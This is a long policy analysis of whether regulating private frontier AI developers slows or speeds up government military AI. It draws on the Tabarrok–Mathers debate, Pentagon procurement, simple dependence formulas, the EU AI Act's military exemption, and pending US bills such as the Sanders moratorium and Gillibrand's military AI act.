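# Does regulating private AI developers reduce or increase government military AI activity?

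## What the question asks, and where it came from

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Governments regulate these companies, or are considering it, and are also their customers. Soldiers and intelligence analysts now use versions of the same chatbots as the public. So it matters how regulating the companies affects military AI activity, meaning the AI that armed forces and intelligence agencies fund, build, buy and use. Some people think restricting the companies would also shrink military AI, because it draws on commercial research. Others think a government makes decisions about its army separately from how it treats companies. Still others think restrictions leave military uses ahead of civilian ones and may move the work into government.

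The dispute in this form goes back to a short exchange in April 2024. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argued against people who want governments to control AI to prevent a catastrophe. He wrote that governments have strong incentives to compete militarily and weak incentives to care about long-term global risk, so they would restrict private developers but keep racing to arm themselves, much as they did with nuclear technology. He granted that government control would probably slow AI down overall, but still expected it to bring a "relative speed up of the most dystopian uses".

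Within an hour, David Mathers replied under the copy of Tabarrok's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. He wrote that whether a government regulates private AI has little to do with whether it militarises AI, because a government can do more in one area without doing more in others. For example, it can leave OpenAI more or less alone while spending heavily on military projects. He added that insofar as companies do the basic science for commercial reasons, any rule that slows them will also slow military AI, whatever the government intends.

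These two replies have slightly different implications. If the decisions were wholly separate, regulation would not affect military AI, but if armies depend on commercial science, regulation would hold them back. The replies are compatible if the first is about what governments choose to do and the second is about what they are able to do. Tabarrok answered other commenters in the thread but not Mathers, so the two never resolved this.

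### From the company to the soldier

Tracing a model from the company that trains it to the service member who uses it helps show what a rule could interrupt.

A company first trains a model by collecting data and running learning algorithms over it, on a very large number of specialised chips, until the model can write, program and analyse. Hardly anything about this stage is military. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that the same data, algorithms and computing power serve both civilian and military ends, and that a general model costs much less to convert than a narrow one. For example, an army can adapt a customer-support model for intelligence analysis. Technology with both kinds of use is usually called dual-use.

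The state and the company then sign a contract. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes, which became the basis of the tools now running on the department's classified networks. A programme called Tradewinds speeds up buying. A company uploads a video of at most five minutes, and once a panel accepts it, officials may skip much of the usual competition between bidders. A defence official said some contracts took less than a week, according to a Wired investigation relayed in Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026).

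The contract also sets what the buyer may do with the model and where it runs. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal that permits "all lawful purposes" subject to limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The model stays on cloud servers, behind safety filters that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use it. Deals can also fail over more routine terms, such as those Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* lists: where the company runs and tunes the model, and whether it may train on the customer's data.

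Someone then has to adapt the model. A company can train it further on specialised material, connect it to military software, or change how readily it refuses requests. The extent of this last change is disputed. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that a document from a lawsuit described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work, but that OpenAI and the department both say the signed contract contains no such wording.

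Installing a model on the Pentagon's systems is the slow step, or used to be. The Pentagon grades computing environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok had cleared it by the end of August 2026. Level 6 covers networks that carry secret data, and a semi-official Level 7 sits above it. In May 2026 the department approved eight companies for Levels 6 and 7. Some of them were still finalising their contracts, according to Breaking Defense (2026), so approval can come before a contract is final. Microsoft once needed 18 months to get GPT-4 into its cloud for top-secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First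 Agenda* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 strategy memo sets a target of installing models within 30 days of their public release.

People then use it, often for noncombat tasks. Vincent reports that ChatGPT Mil supports unclassified paperwork on planning, policy, logistics and administration. Other commercial models run inside Maven, battlefield software from the company Palantir.

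### What a rule can cut off

Tabarrok and Mathers both wrote about regulation in general, which includes rules that affect this chain at very different points. In the comments on Tabarrok's essay at LessWrong, another forum, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo offered a minimal proposal that would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. His maximal proposal would move all research on human-level AI into a single United Nations project. The two would probably affect military AI activity differently.

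Limits on training reduce the research itself. They include a pause, in which companies temporarily stop training larger models, and a compute cap, which forbids models that take more than a set amount of computing power to train. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate whose participants roughly agreed on a design in which governments would ban models above a threshold such as GPT-4's and enforce the ban by monitoring high-performance chips. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would stay legal, perhaps under a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. By the blog's estimate, a six-month pause would slow the improvement of algorithms very slightly and the improvement of chips not at all. An army could spend those months adapting the models it already had.

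Limits on building data centres or on the electricity they use also reduce research, because fewer chips mean fewer or smaller training runs. The same data centres run finished models, so these limits, unlike a training cap, could also restrict soldiers' use of them unless the law exempts the armed forces.

Approval before release is different because the company has already done the research by the time a regulator examines the model. The rule directly restricts only publication and sale, but a company that may never get permission to sell a model has less reason to pay for training it. The effect on the military depends on whether its agencies have pre-release access, meaning they can use the model while the public waits. If they don't, the 30-day target doesn't help them, because the 30 days start at public release and a slow regulator would delay the military along with everyone else.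 The American arrangement of 2026, a voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, at least gives part of the military a role before release, because the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency inside the Department of Defense, runs the tests on unreleased models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

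Companies subject to transparency and audit duties can still do research and sell their products. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of frontier models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI has told California's governor that it would accept annual independent audits. Such duties take staff time and may embarrass a company, but they seem unlikely to increase or reduce military AI activity much.

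The fifth kind of rule limits what companies may sell to armed forces. It restricts contracts but not research. It is the only one of the five meant to restrain military AI; the others affect armies only incidentally, if at all. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, but in November 2026 Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses it meant.

In a much-reported dispute, Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk in March, and a US appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The company limited how its customer could use its product, and the customer stopped buying. The case is good evidence about how a military replaces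 a supplier, but it is evidence about regulation only by analogy, because no law restricted the company's research.

### What counts as more military AI

"Military AI activity" is at least as slippery as "regulation", because there are four things one might measure and they need not move together.

Spending is the easiest to find. Tradewinds had led to more than $3.26 billion in contract awards by February 2026, according to a newsletter's count that Infobae repeats. That figure measures how much the department has committed, not whether the tools are any good.

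In-house development is what the state builds with its own people. The US Air Force developed AI-aided tools for deciding which documents are secret, and the deputy secretary ordered a pilot of them in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Building such tools falls far short of training a frontier model. Someone who predicts that regulation will drive AI "into the state" could mean either kind of work.

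Use of bought models is measured by the number of people who use them. More than 1.3 million people in the Department of War had used GenAI.mil, its chatbot portal, within five months of the portal's launch, according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

Most people in the argument care about capability, meaning what a force can get done with AI, but it is the hardest to observe. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an anonymous official, who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home, said 20 minutes there did the work of four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) on GenAI.mil, though the department says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of them. This is one person's estimate, but it is enough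 to show that a count of a million users is a poor guide to capability.

Spending can even rise while capability falls. Suppose an army pays $200 million a year for the best commercial model. A new law cuts off access to it, and the army spends $600 million a year on its own model, which is eighteen months behind. Spending has tripled, and in-house development has gone from nothing to a large programme. As many soldiers may be using a model as before, but the army is worse at whatever it wanted AI for. These numbers are invented, but the Pentagon does worry about relying on a model that lags. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake because that model might have failed to keep up with the frontier.

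### Slower and still ahead

The question also doesn't specify whether the change is absolute or relative, which explains a fair part of why Tabarrok and Mathers seem further apart than they are. An absolute change means that military AI ends up larger or smaller than it would have been without the rule. Military AI is growing quickly, so it could keep growing after a new law and still be smaller because of it. A relative change means that military AI becomes larger or smaller compared with civilian AI.

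Suppose that without any rule, military and civilian AI would each improve by 100 points over some period, and that with the rule, civilian AI improves by 40 and military AI by 70. Military AI is then 30 points worse than it would have been, but 30 points ahead of civilian AI. Mathers's point about commercial science concerns the loss and Tabarrok's "relative speed up" concerns the lead, so both could be right about the same law. They conflict only over Tabarrok's further claim that governments will themselves "push the AI frontier and train larger models", since a state that did this on a large enough scale could make up the 30 points or more.

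The absolute level of military AI activity matters to people worried about an arms race or about military systems that nobody can control, while the government's lead over private developers may matter more to people worried that a state will overpower its own citizens. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay at LessWrong had the second worry, and feared a "selective pause" in which centralised powers continue more slowly while everyone else stops. Kokotajlo replied that most people who campaign for a pause want one that binds the big companies at the front. That is a fair reply about the companies, but it doesn't address what the military would do during the pause.

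No study directly measures how regulating private AI developers affects government military AI activity, and neither side cited one in 2024. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) addresses a related but different question, whether deregulation makes a country safer. It disputes the belief that dismantling safety oversight brings security through AI dominance, and argues that national security calls for stronger regulation.

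The measurement is missing partly because a clean test would need two similar states, one that capped training and one that did not, and the rules on frontier developers so far mostly require reports and tests. Much military AI activity is also secret. Biddle's outlet had to sue to get some 400 pages of military AI contracts, many of them heavily redacted. So the answer has to come from partial evidence about how far armies depend on commercial models, what governments have done when a supplier became unavailable, what happened with earlier dual-use technologies, and how rival states respond. The degree of dependence matters a lot. Mathers's point about basic science would fail if armies took nothing from commercial research, while a rule that halved commercial progress would also halve military progress if they took everything from it.

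## The view that restricting companies slows military AI

The supply argument, which Mathers put in a single sentence, starts from who pays for the research. Companies develop general methods and models because they expect to sell them to a very large number of ordinary customers. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) complained that training, testing and development remain "firmly in the hands of private companies", which it said gives a few firms a veto over how the United States can use the technology. Even if that is a problem, the army still benefits from research that other customers have largely paid for.

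Armed forces then adapt what they buy. The Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil portal with Google's Gemini for Government, a version of a commercial model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Even projects with no civilian counterpart start from general-purpose models. Defense One (2026) describes a project in the January 2026 strategy that would use agents built on such models to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it).

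If a law slows the companies, the army has less to adapt, even if the law was meant to protect the jobs of cartoon voice actors, as in one of Mathers's examples. A law can have this effect without mentioning training. If it cuts what a company earns from consumers, the company may have less to spend on its next model, and the army then buys a worse model than it would have otherwise.

### How large the loss would be

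A simple formula gives the size of the loss. Let d be the dependence share, meaning the fraction of military AI progress that comes from commercial research. Let r be the fraction by which a law cuts commercial progress, and let g be the state's own effort, which equals 1 before the law. Then

Military progress = d(1 − r) + (1 − d)g

and military progress before the law is also 1. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has a precise measurement of d.

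If an army gets 90% of its progress from companies (d = 0.9) and a law cuts commercial progress by 40% (r = 0.4), military progress falls from 1 to 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64 unless the state responds. To make up the loss, the state has to raise its own effort to 4.6 times its original level. If the army gets only 30% of its progress from companies (d = 0.3), the same law reduces military progress to 0.18 + 0.7 = 0.88, and the state can make up the loss by raising its effort 17%.

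It is easy to work out when a restriction would increase military AI in absolute terms. Military progress has to exceed 1, so (1 − d)g must be greater than 1 − d(1 − r), which is the same as 1 − d + dr. Dividing by 1 − d gives

g > 1 + dr/(1 − d)

The state's own effort must therefore grow by more than dr/(1 − d), which is 360% in the first case and about 17% in the second. The required growth goes to infinity as d approaches 1, because the state has to make up the loss from a base that shrinks toward zero.

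Tabarrok expected governments to push the frontier themselves, and the formula gives how much more their own AI researchers would have to achieve for his argument to hold. If dependence is low, they would have to achieve 17% more. A 17% increase in spending on a favoured area such as AI would not be surprising, since the Pentagon's whole budget rose by more than 13% in fiscal year 2026, to $1 trillion, according to the Brennan Center. If dependence is high, they would have to achieve 4.6 times as much. That would probably take more than 4.6 times the spending, although a law that put AI engineers out of work would make them easier to hire.

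The formula also makes it too easy for the state to replace lost commercial research. It adds the two sources of progress together, so enough government effort can make up for any loss. But much of the state's work is adapting commercial models, which depends on commercial progress. The formula can reflect this by multiplying the two sources instead, with commercial progress raised to the power d and the state's effort to the power 1 − d. With d = 0.9, military progress then falls to about 0.63, nearly the same as with addition, but the state would need to raise its effort about 99 times to make up the loss. With d = 0.3, it would need an increase of about 24%. The figure of 99 shouldn't be taken literally, but it suggests that a heavily dependent army could not make up the loss simply by spending more.

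Changing suppliers doesn't help much either if the law binds all of them. Emil Michael recalled the Pentagon's leaders realising that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). Michael responded by signing up OpenAI and xAI and pursuing Google. That protects the Pentagon if it falls out with one company, but not if a law caps training across the whole industry.

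### What opponents of a pause take for granted

People who argue on military grounds against slowing AI usually accept the supply argument, whether or not they say so. They would have no military reason to oppose a pause at OpenAI or Anthropic if armies got their AI elsewhere.

On 19 April 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, Senator Mike Rounds asked three witnesses about a proposed pause in AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had recently published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The witnesses were Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; and Josh Lospinoso, head of the cybersecurity company Shift5. All three advised against a pause, according to Defense Daily, and Rounds agreed.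 TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S.* reports that he said the greater risk was "taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead of us", and that AI would decide all future competition between great powers.

Rounds clearly assumed that a halt to commercial training would set the armed forces back. The witnesses' reasons for opposing a pause were more mixed. Matheny's main objection was that an international pause would be nearly impossible to verify, and Lospinoso and Sankar both worried about who would set the world's norms for AI. None of the witnesses' concerns depends on the military getting any of its AI from companies.

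Matheny later gave an argument for a pause that people who cite the hearing tend to leave out. He worried about new cyber and biological weapons, and thought their most likely source was a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology. He said the best reason to pause was to give the labs time to improve their security. This extends the supply argument to foreign armies, because if American companies involuntarily supply them too, slowing the companies could also slow those armies.

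A month after the hearing, John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, also rejected the six-month pause. "Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community," he said (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). Sherman thought that neither the public nor the private sector could risk stopping. But the quote is only about what the government would refuse to do, so someone who thought military and commercial AI were separate could have said the same.

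On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined those calling for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported such calls, according to MeriTalk. On 23 September, the day Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He also said the department wanted to "harness" the commercial dominance of American labs for its own purposes, which is consistent with his first remark, since slowing a company counts as disarmament only if its products are, in effect, part of the arsenal.

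Air Force Secretary Troy Meink took the same side that month. He said that winning the AI race was probably among the most important things the United States had to do, militarily and economically, and that it must not lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, which quotes Politico. Meink's statement supports the premise less strongly than Stanley's because it does not specify where the military's AI would come from.

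Mythos is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes a recently departed senior official who said that shutting down the model's use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that some officials believe Anthropic is a big reason the United States is probably six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for defence.

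All of these people may be right, but many of them also have something to gain, and anyone who wants a bigger budget and fewer rules has good reason to exaggerate the harm a pause would do. At the 2023 hearing Sankar asked for at least 5% of the defence budget to go to capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries", Gizmodo reports. That is about $38 billion a year on the $768 billion budget it gives, and Palantir could expect to win some of it. Stanley, who had recently worked in the private sector according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, praised GenAI.mil in the same appearance. The Pentagon's critics Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, call AI a "PR instrument" in the department's pursuit of money. Abiri makes the related charge that both companies and officials use the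 language of an arms race to argue for deregulation.

Officials' actions are therefore better evidence than their public statements. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the National Security Agency kept using Mythos on an "experimental" basis despite the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, after the agency's senior officials argued that finding weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. The exception was embarrassing, and the Pentagon would presumably have avoided it with an equally good model of its own.

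### Years of unused capability

The supply argument is weakest on timing. If better models stop becoming available, an army that has barely begun to use the capabilities of existing ones may not be slowed for some time.

The American military seems slow to adopt AI. At the 2023 hearing, Sankar said it was easier to bring advanced AI to the insurer AIG than to the Army. Lospinoso said most major weapons systems were "not AI-ready" because the Pentagon struggled to get even simple data out of them. Both men ran companies that wanted military business, and their statements are old, but people were still making similar complaints in 2026. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that armed forces take years to turn a new model into a battlefield advantage, so a lead of a few months means almost nothing militarily. A former defence official told the same outlet that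 once models are "good enough", success depends on how fast a force deploys them, what data it has and how well it connects them to its command systems.

Testing is another obstacle. When the Pentagon opened its secret networks to eight companies, it did not add evaluators, testing facilities or lawyers to match, according to War on the Rocks. Operators who don't know how a model fails learn not to trust it, and then work around it. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its people are comfortable with AI agents. It can work on these during a pause. The Air Force also plans to have at least 500 uncrewed aircraft of one type and 500 of another by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*. A pause at OpenAI would hardly change how many it buys, though it might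 affect the software they fly with.

Restrictions on companies could take years to slow an army. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI an army uses is three years behind the frontier, and that each year the army absorbs one year's worth of progress at the old rate. If a law then cuts commercial progress by 40%, the frontier advances by only 0.6 of a year annually. The gap closes by 0.4 of a year annually, so the law doesn't slow the army until it catches up after seven and a half years. If the law instead stopped all training for two years and then lapsed, the gap would shrink to one year and the halt would never affect the army.

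That calculation assumes that the army lacks the people and time to absorb the models it already has. If instead every model spends three years in approval and installation, the army has no stock to draw on, and a two-year halt in training would produce a two-year gap in new military models three years later. Microsoft's 18-month wait with GPT-4 was a delay of this second kind, while the shortage of evaluators is closer to the first. Most armies probably face both, so it is hard to say how much of the loss from a halt these delays would cancel and how much they would only postpone.

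For some uses, the military can adopt new commercial models with hardly any delay. An anonymous official told the New York Times that the Pentagon had put a version of a Gemini model into use within four days of its commercial release. Where staff already have a chatbot portal, a better model can replace the old one without new aircraft or changes to doctrine. Hacking and defending networks is probably the clearest case, because a model that finds more flaws is useful immediately, and last year's model may miss flaws that an adversary's newer one finds. A slowdown in commercial AI would therefore affect the NSA long before it affected the Air Force's drones.

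Military use of AI could keep growing in the meantime, even as the best military systems became less capable than they would have been without the restrictions. Stanley said in the remarks reported by MeriTalk that about 80,000 people in the department used AI before GenAI.mil opened, and that up to 2 million a week do now. Much of that increase must have come from giving people access to existing models.

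### Rules that leave the research alone

The argument is also weak against a law that barely affects research. A ban on selling imitations of actors' voices would please the voice actors in Mathers's example, but it might reduce a large company's revenue so little that its next model would still arrive on schedule. In the formula, r would then be close to zero, and military progress would stay close to 1 however dependent the army was.

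Rules about access and release can also restrict companies without slowing military AI. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign citizens from using Mythos, then lifted the ban two weeks later, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The ban restricted who could use a finished model, and American agencies could still use it. But it also applied to foreign engineers who had helped develop Mythos, so a longer ban might have unintentionally slowed research. In May, President Trump had dropped a plan for a 90-day safety review of new models after advisers argued that it would help Chinese competitors. A company could have begun training its next model during such a review.

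Abiri goes further and disputes that regulation slows innovation at all. He cites a US government pilot of a framework for managing AI risk, in which 67% of participants said the framework had streamlined their work. He also cites a study that found a 15% increase in funding for financial technology firms in regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out products under supervision. This is decent evidence that light rules need not hold companies back, but it is very limited evidence about a ban on training runs above a certain size, which is meant to hold them back.

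If Abiri is right about light rules, the supply argument implies that they would speed up military AI, which is the opposite of what some supporters may hope for. For example, if clear rules made commercial progress 10% faster (r = −0.1) and d = 0.9, military progress would rise to 1.09.

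## The view that the two are separate decisions

Before making the supply argument, Mathers replied to Tabarrok that restricting companies and militarising AI are separate decisions, which a legislature usually makes in different laws. Whether or not it restricts the companies, it can spend a lot or a little on military AI. Mathers concluded that fear of militarised AI is no reason to oppose regulating OpenAI or Google.

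This conclusion requires all four combinations to be possible, and it also requires the government to want roughly as much military AI after the law passes as before, or less. A government may be free to restrict companies without building up military AI and still be more likely to build it up after restricting them, for example because its generals worry about losing a supplier. Legal texts are good evidence of what a government is free to do, but much weaker evidence of how much military AI it wants.

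### One link denied, another asserted

Mathers argued that there is no link between regulation and military AI worth worrying about and, apparently as a fallback, that if there is one, it goes the other way.

The supply argument's formula shows how the two claims fit together. The independence argument is about g alone, the state's own effort, which it takes to stay at 1 however much a law cuts commercial progress. With d for the dependence share and r for that cut, the formula then reduces to

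Military progress = 1 − dr

If the two decisions are separate, regulating private developers still affects military AI. The supply argument then applies in full, because the government does nothing to make up the loss.

Regulating private developers would leave military AI unchanged only if armies took nothing from commercial research, or if the state raised its own effort by exactly enough to compensate, which no government would do by accident.

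Tabarrok's argument works only if regulating AI companies increases government military AI activity, but much of what he wrote gives no reason why it would. Governments have the military incentives he described whether or not they regulate OpenAI, so a government that would have raced to build military AI anyway could race just as hard after the law passed.

### Laws that leave the army out

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a legislature separating the two decisions. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on who makes it, so a private company that writes targeting software only for armies benefits as much as the army does.

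Recital 24, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the EU AI Act, gives the reasons for excluding military AI. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the drafters thought rules on lethal force fit better in international law. These reasons make the exclusion weaker evidence of legislators' motives. They may have wanted to free military AI from regulation, but they also had limited power to regulate it.

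The word "exclusively" matters for a company that sells the same model to everybody. According to recital 24, the Act covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, so its provider must comply, but the Act does not cover an army's use of that system for military purposes.

Suppose a French company trains a large general-purpose model and sells it to banks and to the French army. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company does most of this work once, on the model that both customers will use. The army owes the regulator nothing, but if compliance makes the model late, the army's version is late too. If the company then builds a targeting tool on top of the model and sells the tool only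 to armies, the tool falls outside the Act while the model underneath remains inside. (A model that a company trained solely for an army is a less clear case, because the exclusion refers to AI systems and the Act has separate rules for models.)

So the European text fits both halves of Mathers's comment. The law separates the army from the companies, and research connects them again.

The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The exemption for national security is weaker. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. States also have some choice about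 how they deal with private companies, so the convention binds civilian public authorities most directly, companies less so, and armies not at all. A government that signs it makes no commitment to reduce or increase its military use of AI.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its definition of the "catastrophic risk" that developers must manage excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. New York's RAISE Act likewise places its duties on developers. Neither state could have regulated the US armed forces, because federal law and federal functions take precedence over state law. These two laws are therefore poor evidence of how a government would treat its own army.

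A bill in Congress is a better test, because Congress can regulate the Pentagon. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reuses the Californian exclusion almost word for word, so catastrophic risk does not include a risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Under the bill, a company wouldn't have to manage the risk of its model helping the US Air Force kill more than 50 people in a lawful strike. In a civilian setting, a risk of that many deaths could count as catastrophic if, for example, the model carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight.

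The exclusion takes the government's conduct off the list of risks, but the bill still covers the model. A company that supplies the Pentagon would still have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. If it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, it would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor who reports at least every six months. A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may delay publishing its report on that model, as long as it sends the report to an official at the Department of Commerce.

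The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and a large one by its gross revenues as well as its spending. A Pentagon laboratory that trained a frontier model for the military's own use, and sold it to nobody, would probably not fit these definitions. So under the bill, the government would oversee companies that train models above 10^26 operations while remaining free to train such models itself. The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

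### Bills with no exemption for the army

The laws above mostly require companies to report, test and plan. Bills that would stop development are much rarer, and the people who wrote them have treated the military differently, or possibly overlooked it.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 that his office described as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Under the bill, S. 4214, construction or upgrading of AI data centres "may not commence or proceed" until Congress passes further laws (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The restriction applies regardless of who does the work, and the bill as introduced contains no exemption for the armed forces or any other federal body.

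The definition of a data centre doesn't exempt the military either. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and also sites above 20 megawatts that have very high-power racks or liquid cooling. Under a literal reading, the Pentagon could not expand a classified data centre and Meta could not expand one of its own, but both could keep running the centres they already have.

Other parts of the bill suggest that the drafters weren't thinking about classified sites. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's electricity use, cooling chemicals and noise, and it is hard to imagine the National Security Agency agreeing to that. The later laws that would end the moratorium must also ensure that new data centres receive no government subsidy, which makes little sense for a building the government owns. A version with a real chance of passing would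 probably include a military exemption. But the text as introduced shows that a legislature can restrict companies and the state alike simply by leaving that exemption out.

The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September is harder to interpret. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, meaning roughly an AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. The EU uses the same threshold, but only to require extra testing and paperwork.

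The summary neither mentions nor exempts federal agencies, so it is unclear whether "no person or entity" includes the Pentagon. American courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, a rule that the Supreme Court applied in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" is a wider word and could cover federal agencies. However, the summary's penalties are prison for persons and "the corporate death penalty" for entities, which suggests that an entity is a company. The permits that would follow the pause also seem meant for companies. Stan describes a charter for any company that builds or sells advanced AI, and the threat of losing a charter would not deter the US Army.

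The bill may also restrict the military. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the ban covers acquiring superintelligence as well as developing it, so a company could not lawfully sell such a system to the army even if the army could lawfully own one. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints a press release in which Casar says his aim is that "no one, anywhere" should build AI too powerful for humans to control. Exempting the world's best-funded military would conflict with that aim. Still, the summary's wording leaves it unclear whether the bill covers the federal government, and a court might well want clearer wording before applying criminal penalties to government officials.

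The bill would restrict AI systems with certain warning signs, including the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It is unclear whether the restriction would apply to the US government's own laboratories, which design nuclear weapons. If it does, the bill directly limits a military use of AI; otherwise, the government could keep a capability that it had forbidden to everyone else. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies that broke the ban could also have to hand over their technology to the federal government for destruction. The government would then possess the banned systems, at least briefly.

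Even if the bill leaves federal agencies free to train models, it would pause training at every American company that supplies them. The Pentagon could then lawfully train a frontier model itself but would have nobody to buy a new one from.

The bill is unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans control and that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Tom's Guide reports that it remains in committee. The laws that have passed either exclude military uses or impose duties only on developers, while the bills that might also stop the army have made little progress. With so few laws, this could be a coincidence, but it gives opponents of regulation a better argument than simply calling governments hypocrites. They can say that although a legislature is free to restrict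 both developers and the army, the laws that pass will tend to spare the army.

### Restricting the army and not the companies

If the decisions are separate, a legislature should also be able to restrict military AI while leaving commercial AI alone. Several members of Congress tried to do this in 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill came first, in March. According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), it would ban AI control of nuclear launch and forbid the Department of Defense to use AI to monitor or target people inside the country without a legal basis specific to the individual. It would also ban autonomous lethal force unless it is under strict human oversight and the Secretary of Defense has personally signed a waiver. The bill endorses rapid military adoption of AI in principle, so it isn't meant to reduce military AI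 overall. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say over what autonomous weapons do and require detailed records of how the military chose its targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in June, goes into the most detail. It uses the words "The Department may not", which clearly cover the department, while "no person or entity" leaves that in doubt. The department may not use AI to select nuclear targets or to launch a nuclear weapon. It also may not "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon system, meaning one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Because the ban covers development as well as purchases,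 the department could not get around it by building the weapon itself.

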